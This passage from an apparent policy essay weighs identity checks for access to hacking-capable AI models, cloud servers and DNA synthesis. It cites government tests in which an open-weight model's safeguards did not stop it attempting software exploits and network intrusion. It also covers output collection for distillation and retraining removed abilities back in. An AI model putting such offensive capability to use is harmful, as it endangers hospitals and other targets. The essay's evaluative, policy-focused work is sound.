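In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It said the model could transform cybersecurity because AI could now find and exploit weaknesses in software better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic instead gave partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Nearly 50 partners joined when it began, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. *Project Glasswing*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation, says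 the partners maintain important software and may use the model only for cybersecurity.

This is stricter than what banks do, because a bank will usually serve anyone who passes its checks, while Anthropic chose whom to invite. But no law stopped anybody from using another company's model.

A later arrangement was less restrictive. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic offered one model in two versions in September 2026. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5.1, which declined risky requests about hacking and biology or passed them to other models. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxed those safeguards for organisations Anthropic had vetted. So the student could use the public version for almost all her work without telling anyone what she was researching.

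Some observers suspect that such caution also serves as advertising. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it might produce disinformation and spam, and that society later adjusted to much stronger models. The comparison is a fair warning against taking a company's word for the danger. But a hacking model's danger is easier to test, by giving it software to attack, than that of a model that writes convincing spam.

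### Whom the checks would stop

The intended benefits of these rules are easiest to identify for DNA and hacking. Screening DNA orders is meant to protect people from an engineered disease, and vetting the users of a hacking model is meant to protect hospital patients, among others, from attackers who shut down a hospital's computers. These dangers give security great weight at step 2 of the argument for a restriction. At step 3, a defender of the checks still has to show that they would make people safer.

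A check can turn a dangerous customer away, deter him from applying, or help the police find him afterwards. Serious attackers will try to defeat it with a stolen passport or a front company. Some commenters on the Commerce Department's plans said hackers were savvy enough to avoid verification. Egan and Heim hoped that a rule requiring American companies to tell FinCEN who owns them would make front companies harder to use, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025.

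Customers refused by companies in one country may also go to companies in another. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported the identity checks in the Commerce proposal despite their limits, but advised the department not to monitor foreigners' AI training until allies had adopted similar rules. ITIF, a technology think tank, shared the department's goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but thought the department's methods would be ineffective and would hurt American cloud companies.

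Checks are still useful despite these problems, because a stolen identity costs money and can lead to arrest, and many criminals are careless. Open-weight AI models are a more serious difficulty, because KYC works only while the seller controls the product. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run it without an account, a passport or a large cluster.

British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In one test, models tried to exploit 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained the ability to run any code in 20 cases on average,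 while Kimi K3 never did. In another test, models tried to break into a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and the best models in six or seven. The network had no active defenders, so a real one should be harder to attack.

Vetting the users of the best models therefore keeps a dangerous ability from people who can only download a weaker model, but only for a short time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an estimate by the British institute that open models are four to seven months behind. That delay is valuable if Anthropic's partners use it to repair software that everyone relies on, though it helps a hospital much less if the hospital takes a year to install the repair.

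Customers may also help open models catch up with closed ones. The Decoder reports that President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, one customer with ordinary access to a closed model can help to produce an open model that anyone can use. That is a reason to watch for customers who collect outputs on a huge scale, but checking every customer's identity would not reveal them.

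Unlike software, DNA is a physical molecule that nobody can download. But people can buy benchtop machines that make it, so the 2024 framework covered those too. Until such machines are common and unscreened, a DNA manufacturer's refusal to fill an order is a real obstacle.

### What the customer loses

If the student shows her passport, describes her project and gets the cluster, she has lost some privacy but no options. If the company turns her away, she has also lost liberty. A delay can have the same effect, since a cluster that arrives after her deadline is useless to her. She may also decide not to apply because she does not want to describe an unpublished idea to a company that builds AI models itself.

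The Commerce proposal would have required companies to report each year how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. That figure would have been useful, but neither it nor any other statistic would have counted the people who saw the form and gave up.

Some people are much more likely than others to be refused service. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies report "high-risk" customers to the government. Some of their possible warning signs concern the customer's behavior, such as asking for far more computing power than today's best models need or being unclear about where the money comes from. Others concern ties to a "country of concern", such as a director with a post at a research institution there. A company could come under suspicion because one of its directors is a Chinese-born professor who still teaches in Shanghai each summer. Egan and Heim want cloud companies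 to report such customers, not automatically refuse them, but a cautious company may prefer to lose a customer than risk a penalty.

The Commerce proposal also allowed "special measures" against whole countries. If many people in a country were using American servers for attacks, the department could have forbidden or restricted accounts for everyone there, after considering the effect on legitimate business. A shopkeeper who had no part in the attacks could still have lost his website.

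Anyone a company wrongly refuses needs to know why and needs someone who can correct the mistake. The Commerce proposal would have required companies to plan for redress when an honest customer failed the check or a thief opened an account in her name, though each company would have designed its own procedure. Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements does not include an appeal. Organisations that Anthropic leaves out can ask for an invitation but have no right to one.

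The November rule puts the burden of proof on the customer's side. If a foreign data centre will not or cannot supply enough information, the law presumes that the chip supplier knows of a violation, as WilmerHale explains. This is a sensible way to stop suppliers from ignoring violations, but it treats a data centre that cannot trace every investor behind its customers the same as one that is hiding something. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) advises companies to examine customers with *any* direct or indirect ownership from the 22 listed countries and territories, a far lower threshold than the 25 per cent that banks use.

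### When the records leak

KYC records can make customers less secure. ITIF warned that collecting and sharing them would create new risks for the customers of American cloud companies. For example, an exiled journalist might rent a server to publish news about the government she fled. If somebody stole the cloud company's files, that government could learn her address and kill her.

Small risks add up when many companies hold such files. The Commerce Department estimated that its rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. Suppose there are only 25, and each has a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in any year:

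chance of at least one breach in a year = 1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40 per cent

Most breaches would do much less harm than the one in the journalist's case. But thieves could also use the stolen details to open new accounts, so a leak would help the attackers the checks are supposed to stop.

The department tried to limit the danger. Companies would have had to limit access to records to staff who needed them, and to keep the records for two years after a customer last used or closed an account. The department also asked whether companies should delete the data of customers who turned out to be American. A company could go further by checking a passport and keeping only a note that the customer had passed. The police would then have little information to help trace the customer if she later attacked somebody, so this approach suits a rule meant to turn dangerous people away better than one meant to trace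 them.

### Changing the product

A seller can sometimes make the product less dangerous instead of checking who buys it, which matters at step 4.

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model announced in October 2026. The company removed material about cyberattacks from two stages of training but kept general programming skills, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

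On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, the model scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the changes. The changes doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, without requiring users to identify themselves. But the new model still outperformed its predecessor, so anyone who downloads it gets a better hacking tool than before. Attackers can also try again when the model fails and, because they have the weights, train it further on the kind of material that Moonshot removed.

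So this alternative is far less intrusive than KYC but, on these scores, much less effective than keeping a dangerous model from the public. Removing the material also takes a little of the ability from everybody, including honest people. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations to inspect old software that gets little attention. A small charity with such software might be better off with the full version. It could ask for that version under a scheme like Anthropic's, in which people who need the dangerous ability give up some privacy to be vetted.

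Screening DNA sequences comes closest to combining the advantages. The manufacturer checks the order as well as the person, so it needs to ask hard questions only when the sequence gives a reason to. A student ordering a harmless plant gene has little to explain. Anthropic's two versions of one model work in a similar way. The broad Commerce proposal could not work this way, because a server rented for an attack looks just like one rented for a website.

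### Whether the checks are worth it

Suppose a country requires identity checks for a million foreign cloud customers, 100 of whom are planning serious attacks. The checks stop 50 of the attackers, but 40 of those come back with stolen identities or rent servers elsewhere, so the rule prevents ten attacks. If the checks also wrongly reject one honest customer in 500, about 2,000 people lose their servers, and a million have their details on file.

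An official who reported "50 attackers refused" would have exaggerated the benefit fivefold. Banks' regulators make a similar mistake when they count suspicious-activity reports as crimes prevented. Ten attacks may still be worth stopping, particularly if some would have hit hospitals. Whether the refusals are justified then depends largely on how long the 2,000 have to wait. Most of them lose very little if a member of staff reviews each refusal within a day, but some lose their businesses if there is no appeal.

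An appeal also gives attackers another chance to gain access. If two of the ten attackers won their appeals, the rule would prevent eight attacks instead of ten, and the government would have to decide whether giving 2,000 honest people a hearing justifies the two additional attacks. It could reduce the harm by letting customers use a small server, but not a large one, while they wait.

The balance is different for a cluster that costs $50 million. Its customers are companies with lawyers, and Egan and Heim point out that these companies already hold most of the necessary information for their banks. Very few individuals have to hand over any information. It would be harder to justify asking the same questions of a student who wants a few hundred dollars' worth of computing time, and harder still if she could already download a model with the same dangerous ability.
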